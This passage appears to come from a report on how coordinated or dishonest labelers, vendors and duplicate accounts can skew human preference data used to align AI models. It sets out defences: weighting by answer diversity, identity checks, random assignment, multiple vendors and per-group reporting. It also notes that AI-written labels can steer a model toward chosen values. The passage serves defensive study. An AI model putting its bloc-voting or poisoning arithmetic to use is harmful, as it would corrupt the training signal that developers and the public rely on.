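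Procaccia and colleagues prevent this by weighting each answer by how different it is from the others. C and its copy then split roughly the weight that C had alone, and A stays in front. They prove that, for any small limit, adding a new answer changes the rewards of existing answers by no more than that limit if the new answer is similar enough to one already in the set. The proof assumes that people value similar answers similarly and that the data shows the true share of people who prefer each answer in every pair.

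Procaccia and colleagues illustrated the method with AI-written descriptions of Paris, using AI models to simulate labelers who cared about food, art or romance. Adding near-copies changed the topic that the standard method rewarded most from romance to art, but barely changed the weighted method's rewards. This is a single simulated case, and they don't claim to know how common near-copies are in real comparison sets.

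The guarantee helps against a user or developer who can add answers, but not against a labeler with 100 accounts. That labeler can use the accounts to change the share of votes for A over B, and the proof depends on that share being correct.

### Recruiting labelers and assigning their work

Companies therefore need identity checks to limit duplicate accounts. A company can require a government document and allow one account per document, which makes a second account harder to open. These checks don't stop people from renting out their accounts, and a group of real people working together would still pass them.

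Random assignment limits what a bloc can do once it has joined the labeler pool. Suppose 50 members of a 1,000-person pool want to change the answer to one question, which needs ten votes. If labelers can choose their own questions, the bloc can supply all ten. If the developer assigns people at random, the bloc gets half a vote on average, and its chance of supplying six or more is about two in a million. One or two of its votes could still tip an evenly split question, but the bloc can't choose which question. Community Alignment's annotators worked partly on prompts set in advance, with at least ten annotators on each of 2,582 prompts. PRISM's participants wrote all their own prompts, which captures more of what people care about but lets them choose where to exert influence.

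Quotas make a pool more representative but can reward people for lying about who they are. If a group makes up 10% of the public and 2% of the pool, a developer who weights the pool to match the public counts each member of that group about five times. Anyone who falsely claims to belong to the group gains that extra influence. Recruiters often rely on what people say about themselves, and Kirk and colleagues found that some participants' Prolific details were outdated or wrong.

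Using several independent vendors limits the damage any one of them can do. If four vendors each supply a quarter of the labels and one is entirely corrupt, the median in the earlier example moves by 0.43 standard deviations. The developer can also give all four the same questions and investigate if one gives unusual results. This works less well if the vendors hire from the same pool of contractors, some of whom work for several companies.

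Reporting results by group helps a developer see where a change came from. A 20-point shift within a group that makes up a tenth of the pool moves the overall figure by only two points, which is easy to miss. Petrova and colleagues collected at least 1,848 comparisons from each of their 22 groups, enough to notice a 20-point shift within a group across all topics. On a single political question, most groups would have too few votes to distinguish a campaign from random variation.

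### Replacing labelers with AI

AI-generated feedback removes the human labeler's motive and lets whoever writes the AI's principles choose the values. In training experiments by Zhang and colleagues, GPT-4o's labels could train the same Llama model towards either traditional or secular values, depending on the instructions GPT-4o received. Ali and colleagues object that fixed principles bypass human disagreement and may reflect the views of a small group of developers. A company could ask the public to write the principles, as researchers did for those that Sana and colleagues used in scoring. About 1,000 Americans proposed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes on them. But people voting on principles have the same reasons to misreport as labelers, and a single principle can affect far more comparisons than a single label.
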